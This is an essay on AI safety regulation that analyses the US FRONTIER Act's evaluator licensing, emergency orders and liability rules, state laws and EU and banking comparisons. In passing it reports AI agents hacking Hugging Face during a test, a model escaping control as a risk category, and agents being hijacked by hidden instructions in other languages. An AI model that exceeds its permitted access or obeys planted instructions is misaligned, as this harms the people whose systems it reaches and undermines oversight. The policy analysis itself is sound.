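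Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill the day it was introduced and asked for more tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Trahan's revisions of 19 November would let officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). She had published only a summary by late November, so the conditions for such an order are unknown.

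Larkspur is unelected, and it could be wrong about the filter or recommend a costly fix where a cheap one would do. An official should therefore give the developer a short time to propose an alternative, and the recommendation should bind the developer only if the official then adopts it.

### Emergency orders

The strongest power in the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover all of Heron or only certain users and uses, including use inside the company. It would normally also apply to modified copies of Heron and to later models trained largely on Heron's answers, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by renaming the model.

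The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem if time allowed. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. If the developer requested a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days, only five days would remain to issue a final order. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

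Anyone bound by an order who broke it would face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if they did so wilfully. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges until a final order was issued. A developer that earned $50 billion a year entirely from Heron could therefore lose about $6 billion in sales over 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. This gives one official a lot of power, but judicial review would also be of little use if it came after a catastrophe.

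It's harder to tell when the power would apply. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the risk has to be present or impending, but the disaster can be years away. On that reading, Heron's weak filter might already qualify, and the Secretary could threaten an emergency order over any serious fault that a developer refused to fix. Most commentators read "imminent" as a high bar, though, and a court might well prefer the word's ordinary meaning. Congress should settle this, because the stricter reading leaves officials unable to deal with slow dangers, while the literal one lets them use their most drastic power for routine disputes.

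The Secretary could also do nothing. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July post from the Canary Institute, points out that only IVOs have a duty to refer imminent risks, so the duty covers only about five developers, and that no clause obliges the Secretary to act on a referral. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of issuing an order, but would never have to report a decision not to issue one. A duty to answer each referral in writing would still let the Secretary decide whether to act, and would make a bad refusal easier to trace.

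The bill would make these orders the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used export controls for that reason, as they may have done with Anthropic's models in June, the developer could ask a court to stop them.

### Who else could stop a model

| | Who decides | What they need | When a court gets involved |
|---|---|---|---|
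| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | After a final order |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A similar risk, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Before any order |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | For an order to reduce risk, serious and substantiated concern after its own evaluation | After a decision, if the developer challenges it |

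Anthropic's draft bill would bar federal agencies other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, much as under the FRONTIER Act.

Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from a government that dislikes them. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Bullock accepted that someone who distrusts the executive branch might reasonably want shutdown powers to be weaker, since shutdown powers are the easiest for a president to abuse. Anthropic has more reason than most companies to worry about such abuse after its treatment in June.

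Getting a court order need not be slow. Under US workplace-safety law, officials also have to go to a judge, who can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The burden of proof matters more than speed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, objected that Commerce would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. He also objected that the court would have to consider the harm to the developer but would not be told to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. In a reply included in Mowshowitz's second post, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino conceded that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

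Anthropic's June framework had offered governments a wider choice. They could fine a developer for releasing models with poorly controlled risks, or bar it from releasing more models until it corrected the violation. The second penalty suits the case of Heron's filter well. Customers could keep using Heron, the developer would have a strong reason to correct the violation quickly, and the penalty would be heavier the more important its next release was. To limit abuse, the framework suggested that officials might act only on a fixed list of violations, such as an independent finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on their own view of the danger.

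Mother Jones criticised the October draft because its threshold would exclude a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act, which sets an equally high threshold for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents caused far less damage than that when they hacked Hugging Face, though the Act's incident-reporting rule would at least cover a loss of control.

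The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing. The hack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

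The European Union already has the middle step that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk without having to show that a disaster is imminent. It can also restrict the model or have the developer withdraw it.

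A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Heron's developer, with $50 billion in turnover, could owe $1.5 billion. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day would take more than four years to reach that sum. But a private evaluator's report can't by itself trigger a European order. The Commission would have to read Larkspur's report, take it seriously and examine the model before it could demand a new filter on grounds of systemic risk.

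Illinois relies on its attorney general, who can seek civil penalties from developers that break the state's law. As Bullock notes, the law does not explicitly give any official the power to write further rules. When the audits begin in 2028, the state will therefore have no obvious way to turn an auditor's advice into a binding order.

### Losing the licence

Suppose instead that Larkspur tested the filter for an afternoon, missed the trick and cleared Heron. The sanction for that in the FRONTIER Act is revocation. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding any of the following:

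- The plan that won it the licence was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work.
- A material change compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified did not achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation.
- New technology made its methods obsolete.
- It broke its other duties under the Act.

The rule about models that prove inadequate has an exception. Larkspur would keep its licence if it had identified the fault in a report and recommended an adequate fix, but Heron remained unsafe because the developer hadn't made that fix. Without this exception, an IVO would lose its licence when a client failed to follow its recommendations.

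Apart from the exception, the rule applies whether or not Larkspur was careless. An IVO that did everything a competent evaluator could do but missed a danger nobody had imagined would lose its licence, as would one that never opened the files. The bill also has no penalty for IVOs smaller than revocation. It prohibits them from knowingly misrepresenting material facts, but its fines apply only to developers. An IVO that lied to officials might be prosecuted under general criminal law, but revocation would be the only penalty available for one that was sloppy.

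An official whose only penalty is drastic may never use it. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its criminal conviction over Enron, which left four large firms to audit most big American companies. Three years later KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. The Justice Department settled for $456 million and a promise of reform, and many observers thought it feared losing another large firm. If Larkspur were one of three licensed IVOs, revoking its licence could leave several developers without an evaluator, and the bill gives them no grace period to find another. The Under Secretary should use the rule-making power to add warnings, temporary suspensions and limits on new clients.

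Developers would face almost no penalty for choosing a bad evaluator. If Larkspur lost its licence, Heron's developer would only have to hire someone else. Anthropic's June framework suggests a better incentive, because it counts using an evaluator that is unqualified, or that had too little time or access, as a violation that could stop the developer's next release. A developer would then have its own reason to avoid the cheapest and quickest firm.

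### Would the threat make evaluators careful?

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that independent verification organisations (IVOs) would face a "stark binary incentive" to deliver rigorous results or lose their licences, and would also compete for a good reputation. He expects developers to avoid IVOs known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. That competition could weaken the incentive to be rigorous, because developers might also avoid a strict IVO if it is slow or expensive.

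The threat could also make evaluators warn about everything. Suppose Larkspur's licence is worth $20 million in future business, and Larkspur has 50 minor worries about Heron. Each has a 2% chance of proving to be a serious fault, and Larkspur would lose its licence if it had kept quiet about one. Keeping quiet about a worry therefore has an expected cost of $400,000. If raising it costs $50,000 in extra work and lost goodwill, Larkspur will raise all 50, though on average only one will prove serious. The economist Előd Takáts described this problem in money-laundering controls, where heavy fines for missed cases can lead banks to report so many harmless transactions that investigators learn less from the reports.

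The exception limits this a little, because it protects Larkspur only if Larkspur identified the actual fault and proposed a fix that would have worked. But it also creates an odd incentive. Larkspur loses its licence if the developer follows its advice and Heron still proves unsafe, but keeps it if the developer ignores good advice. Larkspur's best protection is therefore to recommend fixes so demanding that they would surely work, even if the developer is unlikely to carry them out. The bill lists no fine for ignoring its recommendations, so both companies could stay within the law while the filter stayed broken.

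Evaluators might also refuse risky clients. Suppose a careless developer would bring Larkspur $3 million a year in profit but had a 20% yearly chance of costing it its $20 million licence. Larkspur's expected loss would be $4 million a year, so it would decline. A new IVO with no other clients and a licence worth $5 million would accept, because its expected loss would be only $1 million. The developer would then have an inexperienced evaluator when it most needed an experienced one. If every IVO refused, the developer would be breaking the law by having no evaluator, which might force it to improve.

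These effects depend on evaluators believing that officials will revoke licences, and evaluators may not believe it. "Acceptable" mitigation has no numerical threshold, so almost no one could prove before a disaster that Heron fell short of it. The Under Secretary would also have to admit to having wrongly found a plan adequate. I expect few revocations for missed dangers, and more for things that are easy to prove, such as a skipped test or a hidden conflict of interest.

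### Immunity from lawsuits

Victims of a catastrophe would have little chance of holding a careless IVO to account themselves, because the FRONTIER Act would let them sue only over death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. To meet that definition, a person must intentionally pursue a wrongful purpose, knowingly act without any justification and disregard an obvious and very great risk.

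Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the IVO's documents until a judge had ruled on any early request to dismiss the claim. An IVO that followed the Act and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

Oddly, Larkspur would have the most protection in the worst cases. If a cyberattack by Heron destroyed $10 billion of property and injured nobody, the owners could not sue Larkspur even if it had knowingly lied. If Heron killed 40 people, too few to count as a catastrophe, the immunity would not apply and the families might be able to sue for ordinary negligence.

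Lawsuits against small firms would achieve little. If a disaster cost $1 billion, a firm with 40 staff and $10 million in assets could lose everything it owned, and victims would still recover only 1% of their losses. A large accounting or consulting firm could pay far more, so the immunity matters more for firms of that size.

### The PIP breast implants

Hundreds of thousands of women received silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). EU law required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP hired the German certification firm TÜV Rheinland to do this. For years PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

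TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and March 2008, and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to check the quality system, not the implants.

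PIP went into liquidation, so injured women sought compensation from the certifier. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued in Germany for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps to meet their obligations if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court said their work was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

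French courts took longer and reached the opposite conclusion. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015. France's highest civil court quashed the reversal in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. In a separate case, the Toulon court ordered the firm in January 2017 to pay €60 million to about 20,000 women.

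The women's claims would almost certainly have failed under the FRONTIER Act's immunity, because negligence is far short of wilful misconduct. But the case also gives reason not to rely on lawsuits. The Paris ruling came 11 years after the fraud was discovered, and courts in two countries reached different results over the same inspections. Regulators moved faster, with the European Commission recommending unannounced audits in 2013 and the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requiring them at least once every five years.

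The Court of Justice's rule would work badly for AI evaluators if a central body adopted it unchanged. An IVO that waited for evidence of a problem before looking beyond the developer's documents could miss a hidden model for as long as TÜV Rheinland missed the silicone. The regulations should require some unannounced checks of training and usage records from the start.

Limited liability for negligence would be a better compromise than near-total immunity. Congress could cap it at, say, ten times the assessment fee and require insurance up to that amount. On a $1 million assessment, Larkspur would risk $10 million, a loss large enough to hurt but small enough for an insurer to consider covering. The insurer would have its own reason to ask how long Larkspur had spent on the filter. The money wouldn't come close to compensating the victims of a catastrophe, so most of the compensation would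 still have to come from the developer or the state.

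## Dividing oversight between national and local authorities

A national body rarely oversees a field like this alone. Three American states already have laws that would cover Heron's developer, and in the European Union 27 countries share oversight with the European Commission. If two authorities can both require an outside evaluation, someone has to decide whose rules apply and whether one report can satisfy both.

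### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is one national rule that displaces local law. The national rule can instead set a minimum that local authorities may exceed. The national authority can also supervise the largest developers and leave the rest to local authorities, or it can let local authorities supervise every developer and keep the power to take over a case.

| Arrangement | Repeated tests | Local knowledge | Experiment | If the centre goes soft |
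|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central rule | Fewest | Lost, unless the centre asks for it | One approach at a time | Nobody else can act |
| Central minimum | Could multiply | Kept | States can try stricter rules | Strict states still can act |
| Split by size or type | Few, as each developer has one supervisor | Kept for smaller developers | Mostly on smaller developers | The largest developers escape |
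| Local supervision with takeover | Few, if one local authority leads | Kept | Possible until the centre steps in | Local supervisors carry on, but nobody corrects a weak one |

The usual objection to local rules is that developers would have to repeat the same tests. Suppose five states each required their own evaluation of Heron three times a year. At $1 million each, the 15 evaluations would cost $15 million, which a company with billions in revenue can afford. Evaluators' time is scarcer. If each evaluation took six people two months, Heron alone would occupy 15 full-time staff, and five developers would need 75. If the states accepted the same report, Heron would need only three evaluations a year and three staff. Most of the waste comes from states refusing each other's reports, and a law can require them to accept those reports without abolishing their own rules.

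Local knowledge matters less here than in most kinds of regulation. Heron is the same model in Chicago and in Boston, so an Illinois official has no special insight into its hacking ability, but may know much more about which hospitals and water companies in the state have started to rely on it.

The risk of capture is the best reason to keep several authorities. Suppose each authority has a 20% chance of being too lenient with a developer because of lobbying, politics or lack of staff. The chance that four authorities with full powers would all be too lenient is only 0.16% if their failures are independent, though in practice they wouldn't be, since the same companies lobby all four. More authorities also mean more chances of a bad rule. If each independently has a 10% chance of demanding something useless or harmful, there is about a 34% chance that at least one of the four does, and a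 developer that sells one version of Heron nationwide has to obey it.

### What four states require

Press accounts of the state laws disagree about what outsiders must do. A news report that SoylentNews reposted says Illinois requires yearly summaries of independent safety testing. The Illinois Act requires an audit of compliance, which an auditor could complete without asking Heron any questions.

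| State | Outside check | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | None required; developers describe how they use third parties and how far outsiders took part in assessing each new model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Much the same as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Yearly audit of compliance | 2028 |
| Massachusetts (Senate bill, not law) | Yearly audit of compliance, plus an evaluation of the models at least every 120 days | 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a developer first qualifies |

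California has since started to regulate the evaluators. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether evaluators should work inside the leading companies and whether the state should define an adequate audit. California may therefore have a registry of evaluators before it requires anyone to hire one. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

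New York has set up its own programme to test advanced AI systems at a Binghamton University centre, with more than 80 scientists contributing. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. The centre could usefully check published claims by testing the version of Heron on sale, but it could not test a version the developer uses only internally.

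The provision in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3228* would go furthest. It would require each large frontier developer to publish a report on the risks of its models at least every 180 days. An outside evaluator would then independently assess each type of catastrophic risk and state whether it disagreed with the report. The evaluator would also judge whether the developer had redacted too much and how far the models could automate AI research.

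The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the amendment that added these duties, addresses several weaknesses of the FRONTIER Act. The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models. It would publish its own report, whereas the federal bill leaves publication to the developer. Before starting work, it would certify its independence to the state's attorney general and list its funding and its other recent work for the developer. The attorney general would write standards for evaluators and explore licensing them, and could also publish ratings. With money from the legislature, the attorney general would also fund evaluators from public or pooled sources.

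The independence rule and the timetable need more work. An evaluator must have no "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer, but the developer may pay it until other funding exists. A small evaluator with one large client could hardly take that client's money and honestly claim to be financially independent of it. The attorney general would have a year to produce the plan that includes the standards for evaluators, but the first evaluations could fall due within months.

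The two deadlines also work poorly together. The developer must engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report and have an evaluation at least every 120 days. If it published reports on days 0 and 180, it would need four evaluations in a year, by about days 30, 150, 210 and 330. The evaluator on day 150 would be reviewing a five-month-old report. A developer that published every 120 days would need only three evaluations, each based on fresh information.

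These provisions might not become law. The Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights* shows that an earlier draft would only have created a commission to consider requiring outside auditors. The House passed its version of the economic development bill without any frontier AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July. They have until 5 January 2027, when unfinished bills expire (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

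### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Section 9 of the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The second area covers outside checks of a developer's work on catastrophic risk, of its policies, and of its compliance with any rule meant to reduce such risk. It also covers state rules that require a developer to obtain a certificate or to hand over weights, training data or test results for an outside check. The Illinois audit and both Massachusetts duties fall within this area.

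The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal law, in which case the Illinois Act of 2026 would survive, or it could mean obligations beyond the federal ones. Saxena reported that Trahan's office expects the bill to reach the existing laws of all three states. Congress could avoid years of litigation by naming the laws it wants to displace.

States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for what their own governments buy. Illinois could therefore refuse to buy Heron for its state agencies unless the developer had an outside evaluation as thorough as the Massachusetts one. The developer could decline, but it would lose the contract.

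Section 9 restricts obligations on developers, so it may not cover laws about evaluators. California could probably keep its registry and its standards for verification organisations. New York could keep its testing centre, which imposes no obligations on anyone. But neither state could force Heron's developer to give evaluators access.

The displacement would also mean that some developers Illinois would have audited no longer need any audit. For example, a retailer with $20 billion in yearly revenue that has spent $600 million on AI over three years and trained one frontier model would need a yearly audit under Illinois's rules, which cover developers of frontier models that earn more than $500 million a year. It would not need one under the federal bill, which requires audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and Illinois could no longer require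 its own. Other developers would face a new requirement. A start-up that has spent $3 billion on AI but earns only $100 million a year would need a federal audit, although Illinois doesn't require one.

### Heron's developer in Illinois, before and after

Suppose the July text became law on 1 March 2027 and displaced existing state laws. Heron's developer would face these changes.

| Duty | Under Illinois law alone | Under the FRONTIER Act |
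|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | From 1 January 2027 | By 1 March 2028 |
| Report serious incidents | To the state, within 72 hours | To the Under Secretary, within 72 hours, through a channel due by late August 2027 |
| Hire an auditor to check compliance | From 2028, every year | By 1 March 2028, then every year |
| Have an evaluator judge whether the safeguards are good enough | Never | Within a year of the first suitable licence |
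| Face a lawsuit for breaking these rules | From the Illinois attorney general | From the US Attorney General, or from a state one who has opted in |

The compliance audit would hardly change and would start at about the same time, so the big gain would be the IVO's assessment.

The developer would first have a year of lighter obligations, because Section 9 has no delayed start. Illinois, California and New York would all lose the power to enforce their framework rules on 1 March 2027, a full year before the federal rule began. The developer might keep its framework on its website anyway, but it could weaken the framework without breaking any of these laws. Congress could close the gap by letting each state duty run until the matching federal duty starts.

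### What state attorneys general could still do

The bill would partly compensate states by letting their attorneys general help enforce the federal rules. The Illinois attorney general could opt in separately to receive two sets of information. The first includes reports of critical safety incidents and the developer's summaries of risks from internal use, and the second includes the IVO's reports and any violations the IVO chose to refer.

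It isn't clear how much of the IVO's report a state would see. The opt-in clause refers to the unredacted reports that the IVO sends to the Under Secretary. But under another clause, the developer sends states the redacted version, and the clause on access to unredacted files names only federal officials. A state attorney general who thought a redaction was too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it, and would get an answer within 30 days.

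An attorney general who had opted in could sue the developer for the federal penalty and ask a court to order compliance. Before suing, the state would normally have to notify the US Attorney General, who could join the case. The state could not sue if the federal government had already sued over the same violation. If the federal government sued later, the state's case would pause, and would resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without settling the matter.

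These rules spare the developer from fighting the same case twice. They also weaken states as a safeguard against a lenient federal government. A US Attorney General who wanted to protect Heron's developer could file a modest lawsuit and settle it cheaply, which might also end the state's case. Congress could reduce this danger by letting a state object to a settlement before the judge approves it.

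A smaller drafting problem is that states opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, states could end up arguing in court about whether they could opt in at all. Changing "may" to "shall" would fix this. Even with clear rules, a state could not suspend a model or enforce a federal emergency order.

### The argument over preemption

Companies mostly argue for consistent rules. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, quotes OpenAI's Donnie Fowler saying that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI would rather other states copied Illinois. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, calls this "reverse federalism", in which matching state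 laws become a national standard before Congress acts, Broadband Breakfast reported. Illinois legislators had a similar aim. They modelled their bill on the New York and California laws at the urging of industry lobbyists, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

Fowler's car comparison is fair, but it weakens OpenAI's case, because a driver whose engine might explode would want somebody to look inside it. OpenAI also warns that the Massachusetts reviews would slow the release of models that could defend against cyberattacks. The Senate text does not require a company to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would come from the staff time spent on evaluations.

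Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association worries that start-ups will face a costly patchwork of state laws, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Her concern is reasonable for the many state laws on chatbots and particular uses of AI, but weak for outside assessments, because the Illinois audit and the Massachusetts provision apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, made the better objection that Illinois would make companies expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". The state does not, in fact, approve any auditors in advance.

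Anthropic disagrees with OpenAI about the Massachusetts provision. Ryan reported that Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The company wants states to adopt stricter rules as long as there is no federal standard, but its October draft for Congress would have overridden state rules on outside audits. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* lists the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project as supporters of the provision and Google as an opponent.

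Some supporters of state AI regulation want the federal government to take a larger role. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, said that "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that only federal inaction had forced them to. Governor Pritzker also wants federal rules on risk assessment and testing, but ones that build on state laws without overriding them. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze on state AI laws in an earlier House draft, warning that technology companies would use it in court against state measures. The federal government can evidently stop a state bill even without a preemption clause. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican and one of the 203 lawmakers, had sponsored a frontier AI bill that cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state's Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband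 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

The bill's two lead sponsors now disagree about state rules. Obernolte's July text would replace them with a stronger federal system, which has some merit because no state law in force gives an evaluator a role like an IVO's. Trahan's November revisions would keep the federal system and let more protective state laws stand. The danger in the July version is that Congress would permanently limit what states can do, while a later Under Secretary could approve weak IVOs or rarely check their reports.

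Mortgage lending is a warning that companies respond when a stricter local rule disappears. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from state laws against predatory lending. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar (2019) compared national banks in states with and without such laws, and found that the banks freed from a state law increased their use of loans with prepayment penalties after the exemption. The comparison with the FRONTIER Act isn't exact, because the Act would put much more in place of state laws than the bank regulator did.

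Trahan's version has a drawback too. If the Massachusetts provision also became law, Heron's developer would face at least two IVO reports and three or four Massachusetts evaluations every year. The Massachusetts bill already contains a partial remedy. It lets a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting rule by obeying a federal rule that the attorney general has found to be at least as strict, and the attorney general must withdraw that finding if the federal rule weakens. If the same clause covered evaluations, one strong IVO report could count toward both federal and state requirements, and Massachusetts could require more only if federal standards weakened.

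### How the European Union divides the work

The EU's AI Act divides oversight by type of product. Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models such as Heron. National market surveillance authorities supervise most of the AI systems that companies build for particular uses, and national notifying authorities designate the notified bodies that assess some of those systems.

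The Act's preamble justifies central supervision of models on the grounds that the EU can pool expertise. A model also reaches all 27 countries at once, and few of them could afford a team able to test it. Data protection had shown what can happen without central supervision. Under EU privacy law, the country where a company has its European base takes the lead, which gave Ireland much of the work on American technology companies. In December 2020 the Irish authority proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other national authorities objected, a European board made Ireland reconsider, and the fine rose to €225 million in 2021.

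National authorities may be better placed to supervise uses of AI, because they are more likely to know how their country's hospitals work and often already have inspectors for medical devices or machinery. Suppose a small German company uses Heron to build a system that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The German authority would supervise the system, and the AI Office would supervise Heron. If the German authority couldn't finish an investigation because Heron's developer wouldn't explain the model, it could ask the AI Office for help. The office would then have 30 days to supply any information it considered relevant.

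Developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. When a national authority finds a dangerous system whose effects cross borders, it tells the Commission and the other member states. They can object to the measures it takes, and the Commission settles any dispute. The German authority could therefore be the first to learn that Heron gives dangerous medical advice, but it would have no power to make the developer change the model.

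Amendments in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved more of this work to the centre. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the AI Office now supervises both. It now also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some sensitive areas, including law enforcement, border control, the courts and financial institutions. If Heron's developer sold the emergency-room system itself, it would probably have dealt with two authorities before the amendments and would now deal mainly with one, though separate rules apply to AI inside products such as medical devices.

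The amendments also delayed the rules that national authorities were about to enforce. Most rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026. For now, the EU has a working central supervisor and national authorities with little high-risk AI to supervise. The delay gives the national authorities time to hire, which many needed because their governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them. It also means notified bodies will gain little experience of AI before late 2027.

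### How the euro area supervises its banks

Banking supervision in the euro area is divided by bank size, but the European Central Bank (ECB) can take over the supervision of smaller banks. This system has run since November 2014, long enough to show results. The ECB directly supervises the largest banks, which now number about 110 and hold more than 80% of the area's banking assets. A bank normally qualifies for direct supervision if it has more than €30 billion in assets or is one of the three largest in its country. National authorities supervise roughly 1,900 smaller banks under the ECB's general oversight.

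The ECB supervises each large bank through a joint team of ECB and national staff, and the team's leader usually comes from a different country from the bank's. The team includes people who know the local market and speak the language, but is led by someone with fewer local ties. The ECB also grants and withdraws the licences of all banks, large and small, usually after the national supervisor has prepared the case.

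The ECB can take over supervision of a smaller bank at any time if consistent supervision requires it. It did so in April 2019 with PNB Banka, at the request of the Latvian supervisor. The bank's owner was in a legal dispute with the Latvian state. As an outsider, the ECB could judge the bank without appearing to take sides, but the bank was already weak when the ECB took over. In August 2019 the ECB declared that PNB Banka was failing.

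There is good evidence that national supervisors had been more lenient. Before the ECB took over from them in 2014, it reviewed 130 banks by common rules. It found that the banks had overvalued their assets by €48 billion and had €136 billion more in troubled loans than they had reported. Part of the €136 billion reflects different national definitions of a troubled loan, so not all of it is evidence of leniency.

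In their working paper *Supranational Supervision*, Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig (2022) compared loans by different banks to the same firm, so the borrower's own risk could not explain the results. Banks that moved to ECB supervision had to hold more capital against these loans than banks that stayed with their national supervisor. The researchers also found that national supervisors had favoured their larger banks, and that the ECB removed this bias.

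Evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a fixed schedule that the banks don't control. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used this to compare the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. Where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, more banks later failed. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the researchers found no sign that examiners' hopes of a job in banking explained the gap.

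Stricter central supervision had drawbacks. Haselmann and his colleagues found that banks' risk models became less informative under the ECB, which suggests that some local knowledge was lost. Particularly risky lending moved to the smaller banks that the ECB didn't supervise directly. Firms that relied mostly on the more tightly supervised banks had lower sales, employment and investment.

An AI regulator should worry less than a bank regulator about losing local knowledge and more about risk shifting to less closely supervised firms, since a model has no equivalent of a village borrower whom only the local office understands. If only five developers needed an IVO, dangerous work could move to a sixth just below the threshold, and a small developer's model can still do great harm. In banking, the smaller firms at least keep a national supervisor. The FRONTIER Act would supervise the largest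 developers most closely but bar states from auditing the smaller ones it leaves out, such as the retailer with one frontier model.

Congress could adopt the rest of the European arrangement. Illinois would keep its audit for frontier developers too small for a federal one, and the Under Secretary could take over if the state did a poor job or a developer's models became more dangerous. State staff could also join the federal officials who check IVO reports, as national staff join the ECB's teams. A state that feared federal officials were too lenient with Heron's developer would then have someone on the team who had read the unredacted report.

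## Making evaluations count across borders

The European Central Bank can take over supervision of a bank from its national supervisor because the euro-area countries gave it that power in law. No international body has similar power over AI evaluators. If Larkspur clears Heron in the United States, an authority abroad can ignore Larkspur's report and order a new assessment, even though Heron is the same model in both countries.

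### Why a second country might test again

Some repeat testing makes sense. The two countries may be asking different questions, since an evaluation under the FRONTIER Act would weigh Heron's benefits against its risks, while the European Commission looks for systemic risk. Results can also vary by language. In an international exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Canadian testers found it harder to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. They suspected that the models were worse at following Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. An evaluator who tested Heron only in English would miss such differences.

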